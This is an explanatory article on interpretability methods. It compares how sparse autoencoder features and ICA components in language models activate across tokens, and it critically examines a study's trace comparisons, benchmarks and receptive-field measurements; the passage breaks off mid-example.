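# How sparse autoencoder features, ICA components and other linear directions activate across tokens

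## Directions, traces and four meanings of "broad"

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. As it processes the text, it keeps its working state as long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A common method is to choose one direction in the space of those numbers, measure how far the model's state points along it at each word, and look at which words give high values. Some directions give a high value at one word and nothing elsewhere. Others give raised values throughout a passage about banking, on nearly all Arabic script, or on a third of all text for no easily identified reason.

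Researchers tend to call the one-word pattern sharp and the rest broad. But "broad" can mean that a direction responds to many different words, stays active for a long time, depends on a lot of earlier text, or is active often. A direction can be broad in one of these senses and narrow in the other three. Partly because of this ambiguity, treating a sharp direction as a word detector and a broad one as a concept is a mistake often enough to matter.

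### What a model holds at each token

A model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small and public, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 2B has one of 256,000. Tokens do not match words one to one. "The", "the" and "the" with a space in front are usually separate tokens, and one character of a less common script can take up two tokens.

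The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. An embedding depends only on the token, so "bank" starts out the same in a text about rivers and in a text about loans. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

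The residual stream after layer 6 has one vector per token, the activation at that token. Information in these models flows only from left to right. In "The court fined the bank and froze its accounts", the activation at "bank" can reflect the court and the fine but not the accounts, which come later.

A direction is a vector $v$ in the same space as the activations. Its score at token $t$ is the dot product of $v$ with the activation $x_t$:

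$$s_t = v \cdot x_t = \sum_i v_i \, x_{t,i}$$

A direction's score for an activation is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In two dimensions, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the activation (5, 5) a score of 3 + 4 = 7. It gives (4, −3) a score of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, because that activation is at a right angle to it. An activation pointing opposite to the direction gets a negative score. The scores at successive tokens form the direction's trace.

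Scoring conventions differ between methods. For example, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) scales every activation to the same length and subtracts the average before scoring. Comparing the heights of its traces with those from another method is therefore not very informative, but the shapes can still be compared.

### Where directions come from

The most obvious candidate directions are the model's own neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. Each neuron produces one number per token, so choosing a neuron means choosing a coordinate axis. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

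Other methods ignore the axes and compute directions from a large sample of activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are distributed as differently from a bell curve as possible. The reasoning is that a direction with scores near zero on most tokens and extreme scores on a few probably responds to something specific. Scores on an ICA component can be positive or negative, and the two signs may mean different things.

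To build a probe, a researcher collects activations from texts labelled as having or lacking some property, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. This works only for a property that someone thought of in advance. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that simple baselines such as probes tend to beat sparse autoencoders at detecting a known concept, while sparse autoencoders are useful for finding concepts that nobody specified.

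The case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rests on the superposition hypothesis, which proposes an explanation for why neurons are polysemantic. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This is possible because a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but a great many more at nearly right angles. The small overlaps between directions do little harm as long as few directions are in use at once. Text tends to meet this condition because it is seldom about, for example, DNA sequences and Arabic grammar at the same time.

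If the hypothesis holds, any method that finds at most $d$ directions, such as PCA or standard ICA, must leave out some properties or combine several in one direction. SAEs therefore use a dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions. The public SAEs for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 features per layer in a space of 768 dimensions, 32 times as many. Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B often have 16,384 features for 2,304 dimensions.

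With a dictionary of that size, infinitely many combinations of features would rebuild the same activation, because finding 24,576 scores from 768 numbers is like solving 768 equations in 24,576 unknowns. Bricken and colleagues point out that the task is possible only because the wanted solution is sparse, with almost all of the scores at zero. Sparsity is therefore part of the definition of an SAE feature, and it affects what the traces look like.

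The contrast with neurons is less stark than it seemed in 2023. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. But sparsity concerns how few units are involved in a computation, and a unit that is rarely involved can still have several unrelated meanings.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes in one activation $x$ and tries to rebuild it. It has two steps:

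$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its row with the activation, plus a constant. The function $\sigma$ then sets low values to zero, which gives the feature's score, a number that is zero or positive. The decoder multiplies each active feature's decoder vector by its score and adds the result to the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$.

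Training lowers the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the original and the copy, under some pressure to keep most scores at zero. Four ways of applying the pressure are in common use:

- An L1 penalty adds the sum of the scores to the loss, which pushes weak features to zero and also shrinks the scores of the features that stay on.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at each token and zeroes the others.
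- BatchTopK applies the same budget to a whole batch of tokens, so that one token can use more features than another.
- JumpReLU gives every feature a learned threshold of its own, and a score that clears the threshold keeps its full value.

The distinctions are less clear in practice because researchers commonly convert a trained BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold for all features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) includes this step in its standard procedure.

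None of these methods connects a token with its neighbour. The loss treats each activation as a separate example, so a feature that would usefully stay on for a paragraph has to lower the loss separately at every token. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that standard SAEs therefore assume that the concepts at one position are uncorrelated with those at another, and that language plainly violates this assumption.

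With TopK, a feature's trace also depends on the other features, because only the $k$ largest pre-activations are kept. Suppose $k$ is 50 and a feature has a pre-activation of 4 at both "court" and "fined". If 49 other features exceed 4 at "court", the feature is active there. If 50 exceed 4 at "fined", it is inactive there, leaving a gap in its trace even though the activation's projection onto its encoder row is the same at both tokens.

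The phrase "the feature's direction" is also ambiguous. Each feature has an encoder row, which determines its score, and a decoder vector, which determines what it contributes to the copy, and the two can differ. Most authors mean the decoder vector. Some of them skip the threshold and take the dot product of the decoder vector with the activation, which gives a number at every token, including those where the feature is off.

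That choice can change the results considerably. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, took both measurements on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. After a feature had been active, later activations still pointed along its decoder vector more than usual. The effect faded faster in text stitched together from sentences in unrelated documents, so at least part of it depends on the continuity of the document. A single spike in an SAE trace is therefore poor evidence that the model dropped the information at the next token.

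### Three invented traces

Here are three directions scored on the example sentence. The scores are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | The | court | fined | the | bank | and | froze | its | accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direction A looks like a detector for "bank", B seems related to law or finance, and C looks like a detector for "the". A reader would probably call A and C sharp and B broad, which is reasonable if "broad" refers to the range of words a direction activates on.

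That judgement is based on lexical concentration, which is how much of a direction's activation falls on one vocabulary item. A simple measure is the top item's share of the total score. For A it is 9 out of 9, or 100%. B's scores add up to 24, and its highest-scoring words, "bank" and "accounts", have 6 each, so the top share is 25%. C also gets 100% if "The" and "the" count as the same item. Counting them separately would give a misleading 50%. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* by ignoring capitals and leading spaces when they count. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) instead uses the entropy of the tokens on which a direction is active, which is zero for a direction with one trigger and grows with the number of triggers.

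One sentence is too little text for either measure. Suppose A is active 1,000 times in a large corpus, always with a score of 9 and never more than once in a text. If 400 of those activations are on "bank", 350 on "lender" and 250 on "insurer", its share is 40% and the label "detector for the word bank" is wrong, even though each of the 1,000 traces has a single spike. B's 25% is also unreliable. No word in the sentence except "the" occurs twice, so any direction that is active on several content words will look spread out.

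A direction's span is the length of the run of neighbouring tokens in one text over which it stays active. A's span is one token. B's depends on how one treats gaps. Its longest unbroken run is two tokens, "court fined", but if a single inactive token does not end a run, B's span is eight tokens, from "court" to "accounts". The inactive tokens in that stretch are "the", "and" and "its", and a sensible analyst would probably include them in the run.

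Real traces have such gaps too. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script that did not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. Another Arabic feature was active there instead, so either trace alone would understate how continuously the SAE detected Arabic.

A direction with a wide vocabulary does not necessarily have a long span. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition for expecting one. In a sentence that explains photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should be active from beginning to end, and a feature for plural nouns only at words such as "plants". That seems right as a description of what one would like from a feature, but standard SAE features often don't behave this way. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) observes that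 conceptual features commonly fire at scattered positions across a text. The version of A that responds to banks, lenders and insurers would be a direction of this kind. Luo and colleagues measure what fraction of a rise in score remains a given number of tokens later, which gives a number for span without having to decide which gaps end a run.

The trace doesn't show how much preceding text a direction needs. For example, A's score of 9 on "bank" might come from the word alone, in which case A would also score 9 on a text containing only "bank". Or A might respond to banks in legal trouble, and the score would appear only when the model has read at least "court fined the bank", four tokens including the target. The row in the table would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires shortening the preceding text, running the model again and checking whether the score reappears,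 which is the idea behind Liu and Han's effective receptive field.

The clearest examples of sharp features that do more than detect a word come from Bricken and colleagues. In one of their larger dictionaries, they found over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of context. One responds to "the" in writing about machine learning, where likely next words include "dataset" and "classifier", and another in abstract algebra, where they include "quotient" and "subgroup". Such a feature has about as narrow a vocabulary as possible and a span of one token, but its activity still depends on the topic of the text, which the token "the" doesn't indicate.

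The opposite combination is also possible. A direction for Arabic script could stay active for a whole page without depending on preceding text, because each token is recognizable as Arabic script on its own.

Finally, firing rate is the fraction of all tokens on which a direction is active. Within the sentence, it is 1/9 for A, 5/9 for B and 2/9 for C, so B has the highest rate. The order can change over a whole corpus. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of tokens, "bank" makes up 0.01%, and legal and financial passages make up 1% of the corpus (these numbers are also invented). If A responds to every "bank", its firing rate is 0.01%. If B is active on five tokens in nine within those passages and nowhere else, its rate is about 0.56%. C responds to only one word, "the", but its rate is 5%, roughly nine times B's.

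So how often a direction fires does not determine whether it is general or detects a single word. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens in the work of Bricken and colleagues, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was active. The feature was therefore active on at most about 0.16% of tokens, yet it covered a script that several languages share. For comparison, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

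Most of these measures depend on what counts as active, so the choice of threshold can change them a surprising amount. If we apply a threshold of 4.5 to direction B and keep the scores above it unchanged, as JumpReLU does, the 3 on "court" and the 4 on "fined" become zero. B is then active on three of the nine tokens, its top share rises from 25% to 35%, and its span starts at "bank", even though the model and the direction are the same.

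Training determines the threshold above which an SAE feature fires, but an ICA component has no such threshold. It has a positive or negative score at almost every token, so its firing rate is undefined until a researcher picks a cut-off. Any difference in firing rate between an ICA component and an SAE feature therefore depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

One reason to raise the threshold is that weak scores are often the least interpretable. Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic when the Arabic feature was barely active, compared with 98% when its score was above 5. An analyst who looks only at the highest-scoring examples, which is the usual way to label a feature, would see a nearly perfect Arabic detector and miss the non-Arabic tokens that weakly activate it.

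## ICA components and SAE features on the same sentence

Liu and Han ran ICA and a public SAE on the same sentence about a visit to a bank and compared their activations across tokens. The strongest SAE features mostly had high scores at a single token or a short run of tokens. Several ICA components stayed high across the related words "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han conclude that SAE features tend to mark localized events while ICA components more often follow a context, and they recommend using the two methods together.

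ICA components and SAE features clearly activate differently on that sentence, but it is much less clear how much of the difference comes from the directions and how much from the way each method turns a direction into a score. Separating the two requires knowing what ICA does to an activation.

### How ICA finds a component

The University of Helsinki's introduction to ICA gives the example of several people speaking at once in front of several microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and ICA is meant to recover the separate voices without information about who stood where. It relies on the fact that a mixture of independent signals usually has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the separate signals do. If a weighted sum of the recordings has a distribution far from a bell curve, it has probably isolated one voice.

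ICA is often explained as a way to separate the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones. In a language model, the entries of the activation take the place of the microphones. The analogy is imperfect because speakers can talk independently, while properties of text often occur together, as legal and financial topics do. It is therefore safer to think of an ICA component as a direction with an unusual distribution of scores than as a source recovered from the model's state.

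Liu and Han fitted ICA to activations from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected one million activations at random positions in Pile-10k, a sample of a large public text collection. They cut documents off at 1,024 tokens and computed each activation with all the preceding text in the document as context.

The procedure first divides each activation $x$ by its length (row normalization), which gives a vector $\bar{x}$ of length one. It then subtracts the average activation $\mu$ (centring), which gives $\bar{x} - \mu$.

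Next comes whitening. Activations usually spread much further along some directions than along others, and their entries are correlated. Whitening multiplies by a matrix $K$ that removes the correlations and gives every direction a variance of one:

$$z = K(\bar{x} - \mu)$$

In two dimensions, whitening would turn a long tilted ellipse of points into a round cloud. PCA can't single out a direction in this cloud because the variance is the same in every direction, and rotating the cloud doesn't change that. The shape of the score distribution still differs between directions, and ICA uses these differences to choose a rotation.

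FastICA, the algorithm that Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999 and that Liu and Han adapted, measures the shape with the function $\log\cosh u$. It grows like $u^2/2$ when $u$ is small and only like $|u|$ when $u$ is large. For scores that follow a bell curve with variance one, its average is about 0.37. Now take a direction that gives 0 on 99% of tokens and either +10 or −10 on the other 1%. Its variance is also one, but its average $\log\cosh$ is only about 0.09. The contrast of a direction $w$ is the squared gap between its average and that of a bell-curve variable $\nu$:

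$$J(w) = \left(\mathbb{E}[\log\cosh(w \cdot z)] - \mathbb{E}[\log\cosh \nu]\right)^2$$

FastICA looks for a rotation $W$ whose rows all have a high contrast, adjusting them together and keeping them at right angles to one another. (Liu and Han print a shorter objective, the maximum of the average $\log\cosh$ itself. Read literally, that would favour a direction that gives +1 or −1 on every token, with an average of 0.43, over the selective one. It is best taken as shorthand for the gap.)

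The scores are then $s = Wz$. Liu and Han combine the rotation and the whitening into a reading map $R = WK$, which maps a normalized, centred activation to its scores. A writing map $D$, the pseudoinverse of $R$, maps scores back to activations and gives the direction that each component adds. $R$ and $D$ correspond roughly to the encoder rows and decoder vectors of an SAE.

Each component's scores have a variance of one over the fitting sample, so a score of 10 on any component is ten standard deviations from the average. The sign of a score is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both a component's row in $R$ and its column in $D$ doesn't change the fit. Liu and Han therefore label the positive and negative sides of a component separately.

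In a space of $d$ dimensions, standard ICA returns at most $d$ components, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small, 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B and 2,048 for Qwen 3.5 2B. With all $d$ components, the scores determine the normalized activation exactly, and ICA does not set small scores to zero. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE as ICA with a noise model added.

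### Why earlier fits failed

ICA is much older than SAEs, and interpretability researchers had already tried it as a baseline. Liu and Han argue that it did badly partly because off-the-shelf implementations work poorly on language model activations. A few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest, and these outliers distort the fit. A few components also keep oscillating long after the others have settled. The usual stopping rule requires every component to settle, so one unstable direction out of 768 is enough for the software to reject a whole layer.

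With one million unnormalized activations from GPT-2 Small, ICA met the usual convergence rule on only 2 of the 12 layers. Row normalization raised that to 8. Liu and Han then added a fallback that accepts a layer once 95% of its components have converged and flags the remaining components as unstable, which raised the number to 10. The total number of iterations fell from 3,492 to 2,741. For layers that still fail, their procedure halves the number of components and tries again.

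Most layers had no usable fit without these repairs. However, row normalization discards the length of the activation, so no component can respond to it. In layers refitted with half as many components, the components no longer span the full space.

### Do the two methods find the same directions?

If ICA components and SAE features were the same, their traces should look alike, apart from the scoring. Liu and Han checked this by comparing each component's writing direction with the SAE decoder vectors in the same layer and finding the one with the largest absolute cosine. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles.

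Most components matched their nearest SAE feature moderately well, while others matched closely or very weakly. Liu and Han took the lowest, median and highest matches from a random sample of 50 components per model, nine components in all. For each one, they found the text on which the component had its largest absolute score and checked whether the nearest SAE feature was active at the same token.

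| Component | Liu and Han's label | Largest cosine | Nearest feature at the component's top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0, C395 | Water, removed | 0.10 | Inactive |
| GPT-2, layer 0, C192 | After | 0.44 | Active, highest of all features |
| GPT-2, layer 10, C142 | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | Active, 14th highest |
| Gemma, layer 6, C216 | 71 in "No." | 0.09 | Inactive |
| Gemma, layer 12, C466 | Accusation of bad behaviour | 0.43 | Active, 33rd highest |
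| Gemma, layer 24, C510 | Female-centred narrative | 0.73 | Active, 3rd highest |
| Qwen, layer 1, C834 | Certain name | 0.08 | Inactive |
| Qwen, layer 18, C1794 | Study protocol | 0.42 | Active, highest of all features |
| Qwen, layer 22, C511 | Either/or, whether/or | 0.68 | Active, 3rd highest |

The lowest cosines are no higher than expected by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to another random direction would usually have an absolute cosine of about 0.15. The equivalent figures for the Gemma and Qwen SAEs are about 0.08 and 0.09. C395's nearest feature is therefore not a meaningful match, so it is unsurprising that the feature was inactive.

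The median matches are well above chance but still loose. A cosine of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees, and 0.75 to 41 degrees. Cosine is also a poor predictor of how highly a feature will rank at a token. The nearest feature to the "after" component had the highest score of any feature at its top token, with a cosine of only 0.44, while the much closer match to C142 ranked 14th.

Whether a matched feature is active at one token is weak evidence, and activity is weaker evidence the more often the feature fires. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features, lists a firing rate of 9.573% for feature 29658, the closest match to C142, so that feature would be active at about one token in ten by chance. The site lists a rate of 0.253% for feature 9501, the match to Gemma's C510. That feature would be active at the component's top token by chance only about one time in 400, so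 its activity there is much better evidence that the two respond to the same thing.

The meaning of feature 9501 is open to argument. One automatic label on Neuronpedia connects it with positive affirmations and encouragement, which Liu and Han consider wrong. They tested the feature on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese, and it scored 99.5. The same sentence about a man scored 77.0, and one about a man who likes cars, football and video games scored 40.75. They interpret the feature as a direction for gendered narrative. But changing the person lowered the score by 22.5, while changing the hobbies lowered it by a further 36.25. The feature also makes the model more likely to predict words such as "yoga", "Netflix" and "podcasts", and another automatic label on Neuronpedia is about activities, entertainment and downtime. Leisure interests with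 a gendered slant would fit this evidence at least as well as a female-centred narrative.

Both of these features seem to detect more than a single word. Feature 29658 has a firing rate close to 10%, the threshold at which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a feature dense, and feature 9501 activated on sentences about quite different hobbies. The SAEs in the comparison therefore contain features that are broad in at least some sense, even though the plotted ones all look sharp.

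### The traces on the bank sentence

In the test sentence, a woman called Maya stops at the bank before a trip and waits in line to deposit a check and withdraw cash for the weekend. At each token, Liu and Han picked the GPT-2 Small ICA component with the largest absolute score and the SAE feature with the highest score. They then plotted the scores of every component and feature they had picked across the whole sentence, dividing each row by its maximum so that it peaks at one.

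Most of the selected SAE features peaked at one token or over a short span. Several ICA components varied more smoothly from token to token, and some followed the financial words through the sentence. As further examples, Liu and Han plotted the same sentence on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, picking the top two components and top two features at each token. They didn't calculate a span or any other measure of smoothness for any of the three models.

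They also looked at two components from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small in more detail, using the bank sentence and one about a woman who arrives at a library to study for an exam. C67, which they label as financial, stayed near zero throughout the library sentence. In the bank sentence it rose around "bank" and was still active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". C273 rose over "arrived at the library to study", with its highest values near "to study", and responded again in the bank sentence to stopping somewhere and waiting in line to do something. Liu and Han interpret it as a direction for arrival or purpose. (Anyone who wants to look these up should note that component numbers are specific to each fit, according to the model card for a later ICA Lens release. That release has 768 components in all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and its C67 need not be the same direction.)

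C67's trace rules out a detector for the word "bank" alone, but it is weaker evidence on whether C67 tracks a financial context or responds separately to each of many financial words. "Deposit", "withdraw" and "cash" would suggest finance in almost any sentence. "Check" is more informative because it has common non-financial meanings, but one ambiguous word isn't much of a test. In another of Liu and Han's texts, Maya visits a teller and later sits on the "grassy bank" of a river. There, a component labelled financial is still among the five strongest at layer 6, behind two labelled for places. Either the word "bank" or the earlier visit could be responsible. Liu and Han's effective receptive field is designed to distinguish these explanations by cutting off the preceding text.

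The curves for C67 and C273 show absolute scores, which hides the sign. A component that scored +4, −4 and +4 on three successive tokens would look like a steady plateau. This may not have happened with C67, but checking would require a signed plot.

### How a threshold produces a spike

The bank sentence example compares unthresholded ICA scores with thresholded SAE scores. The following invented scores for a single direction on some words from the sentence illustrate how much this could matter. The words between "bank" and "to" are omitted.

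| | bank | to | deposit | a | check | and | withdraw | enough | cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Divided by the maximum | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Threshold of 8, then divided by the maximum | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row looks like one of Liu and Han's ICA traces, with activation for a financial context that rises and falls but never disappears. The third looks like a detector for "bank", though both rows come from the same direction in the same model. A threshold of 4 would leave five separate peaks, one at each financial word, and a threshold of 6.5 would leave only "bank" and "cash".

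Dividing by the maximum makes this worse. Suppose the SAE uses a plain ReLU with a negative bias, which subtracts the threshold from the scores above it as well as cutting off those below. The score of 9 at "bank" then becomes an activation of 1. Division scales this back up to a full-height spike, so the plot doesn't show that the score barely passed the threshold.

The real SAE for GPT-2 Small uses TopK, so a feature could also be zero at "deposit" because enough other features were stronger there. Luo and colleagues' measurements along decoder vectors suggest that a feature's direction often persists in the model's activations at tokens where the feature is zero, at least in the models they tested.

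To compare how far the two kinds of direction depart from a bell curve, Liu and Han projected the same normalized activations onto ICA directions and SAE decoder vectors, with no threshold on either. The ICA scores had heavier tails (a higher excess kurtosis) in all three models, so ICA components were typically more selective when both were treated as plain directions. This makes it hard to maintain that SAE directions are sharp and ICA directions smooth regardless of the scoring. It doesn't show that ICA components have shorter spans, because a heavy tail over a million tokens could come from a few long passages as well as from many isolated words.

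### Selection and dictionary size

The way Liu and Han picked the directions to plot also favours spikes. A direction enters the plot only if it has the highest score at some token. If a financial feature scored 5 at every word in the sentence, but word-specific features reached 20 at their own words, the financial feature would never appear, and the SAE would seem to contain only word detectors. Taking the top two at each token, as in the Gemma and Qwen plots, helps only a little.

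The same rule probably has a different effect on ICA components. Whitening puts them all on a common scale, so a broad component that is unusually active relative to its typical level has a fair chance of ranking first. SAE scores have no such scale, so a feature with typically large scores can outrank one with typically small scores. The number of candidates also differs greatly.

Liu and Han describe the SAEs only as public, but they can be identified from the feature numbers and labels in the overlap test. The GPT-2 SAE is OpenAI's version 5, which has 32,768 features per layer and is different from the 24,576-feature SAEs described earlier. The Gemma SAE is from Gemma Scope. For Qwen, they cite *Qwen-Scope* (2026), whose SAEs for this model have 32K features and keep either 50 or 100 per token. They probably used the same SAEs for the traces.

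| Model | Most components ICA can find | SAE features per layer | Features per dimension | How the SAE zeroes scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 32,768 | 43 | TopK |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 7 | JumpReLU |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 2,048 | 32,768 | 16 | TopK |

An SAE dictionary with 43 times as many entries can have separate features for "bank", "deposit" and "withdraw". ICA has only 768 components for all the English, code and other text in the sample, so it may combine several financial words in one component. If so, a component that seems to represent financial context may partly result from having too few components.

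The Gemma comparison is less fair than its seven features per dimension suggest, because it probably used fewer ICA components than the table implies. In Liu and Han's random sample of 50 Gemma components, the highest component number outside the embedding layer is C890. Full fits would have numbers up to about 2,300, so most of these layers were probably refits with 1,152 components or fewer. That would mean at least 14 features per component.

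The two methods also used different training text and context lengths. Neuronpedia lists the GPT-2 SAE's dataset as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a context of 64 tokens. The ICA fit used Pile-10k, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. A direction that tracks something over several hundred tokens would be hard to learn from 64-token contexts with any method.

The difference may still be real. Sparsity may well push SAEs towards single tokens, and because the threshold is part of an SAE feature, someone who uses SAE scores in practice will see the spikes. But the comparison doesn't show whether the model itself represents "financial context" along ICA's direction and only "bank" along the SAE's.

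A matched comparison would need many texts, chosen before anyone looks at the traces, and a rule for choosing directions that doesn't depend on whether they peak in the test text. The close pairs from the overlap test would be a good starting point, since each pair is nearly the same direction found by two methods. Researchers could score both members of each pair without a threshold, then again with thresholds that give them equal firing rates. If the difference in span disappeared in both cases, it came from the scoring. They would also need a measure of span, such as the one Luo and colleagues use, the fraction of a rise that remains some tokens later. As a control, they would need text stitched together from unrelated documents.

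The effect of dictionary size needs a separate test, which could use Matryoshka SAEs. These are trained so that the first part of the dictionary works on its own, and released versions are available for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Liu and Han used small prefixes of them in a benchmark but not in the trace comparison. Another option is to increase the number of ICA components. In *Future projects*, a list on their project site, Liu and Han suggest fitting ICA to several datasets and comparing the resulting components in the same activation space, or using ICA variants that allow more than $d$ components.

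### What the benchmarks add

Liu and Han also tested whether ICA components are useful, using two of the eight evaluations in *SAEBench*. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced the suite because earlier work relied on measures with unclear practical relevance.

Sparse probing tests how well a handful of directions can identify a property of a text, for example whether a news article is about world affairs. It averages each direction's scores over all the tokens in an article and picks the $k$ directions whose averages best separate world news from other news. It then trains a linear probe on those $k$ averages and tests it on new articles. Because ICA scores can be positive or negative, Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative side, which gives up to 1,536 candidate directions in GPT-2 Small.

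ICA was competitive with the public SAEs across two layers in each of the three models. It did consistently better than PCA and ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat the small Matryoshka dictionaries. This is a good result for a method with so few directions, and it suggests that when SAEs do worse than ICA, having too many features to choose from isn't the only reason.

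Averaging the scores over tokens removes the token-to-token variation that the trace comparison examines. On a nine-token text, a direction that scores 9 at one token and zero elsewhere has an average of 1, and so does a direction that scores 1 at every token. The probe receives the same value from both. ICA's success at sparse probing is therefore compatible with smooth traces, spiky ones or any mixture of the two.

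The other test, targeted probe perturbation, trains one probe for each class of text, finds the $N$ directions most associated with a class, ablates them by setting their scores to zero, and rebuilds the activation. If the directions are good, this should make the probe for that class less accurate and leave the others mostly unaffected. ICA did better than the public SAEs when $N$ was small or moderate, but at larger $N$ the SAEs matched it and sometimes did better.

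Part of this is probably because the same $N$ is a much larger fraction of the ICA dictionary than of the SAE dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, 500 is about a third of the 1,536 ICA component sides but only 1.5% of the 32,768 SAE features. On their project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, Liu and Han give this as the reason for ICA's side effects at $N = 500$. The size difference is also a reason for caution about ICA's lead at small $N$, because each ICA component accounts for a larger share of the activation space.

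The test itself is a more serious problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench and recommended against using targeted probe perturbation at all. Part of the audit used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could measure how closely each SAE recovered them. Across SAEs, the perturbation score at $N = 10$ had almost no rank correlation with recovery (−0.03). The correlation rose to 0.60 at $N = 500$. But when Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, perturbation scores at $N = 50$ and above fell as training continued, so less-trained SAEs scored higher.

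The scores are also noisy at small $N$, where ICA has the advantage. Chanin evaluated the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. At $N = 50$ the average score was 0.094, and the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Liu and Han average over layers and datasets, which should reduce the noise but would not correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

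Sparse probing did much better in the audit. In the artificial setting, its accuracy on single known features correlated with SAE quality at 0.70 for $k = 1$ and 0.76 for $k = 4$. By $k = 16$, however, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 99%, even though some had recovered the true directions considerably better than others. Two methods could therefore tie on an easy task even if one had found better directions. On the real Gemma SAE, accuracy was 72% at $k = 1$ and 85% at $k = 5$, so Liu and Han's comparison at small $k$ has more room to separate good directions from bad ones.

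Chanin tested SAEs but not ICA, so the audit doesn't show that ICA's lead in the perturbation test is false. However, it leaves little reason to rely on that lead. Liu and Han acknowledge the audit in a footnote and call the test a diagnostic to read alongside their other evidence, though their abstract still presents ICA's better score as one of the main results.

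## How much preceding text an ICA component needs

We can't tell from the bank traces whether a component such as C67 depends on a financial setting or responds to each financial word wherever it occurs. To distinguish these cases, Liu and Han measured each ICA component's effective receptive field (ERF), which is how much text it needs, in all three of their models.

### Cutting the text short

Liu and Han first select the examples where a component is most active. They find the token with the component's largest absolute score and keep every example whose score has the same sign and is more than half as large in absolute value. This typically leaves about 20 examples per component.

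They then run the model on only the last token of each example and recompute the ICA scores. If that doesn't recover the component, they try the last two tokens, then three, and so on up to 11. The component counts as recovered when its score at the target token is among the 15 largest in absolute value and has its original sign. The shortest length that recovers the component is the ERF of that example. If no length does, the example gets a value of 11 and a flag. The component's ERF is the average over its examples.

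Suppose a component's highest score anywhere is +16, so every example above +8 counts. One of them ends with "the court fined the bank" and has a score of +12 at "bank". Here are some invented results for the shortened text:

| Text the model receives | Score at "bank" | Rank by absolute score | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | +1.1 | 140 | No |
| the bank | −4.4 | 12 | No, wrong sign |
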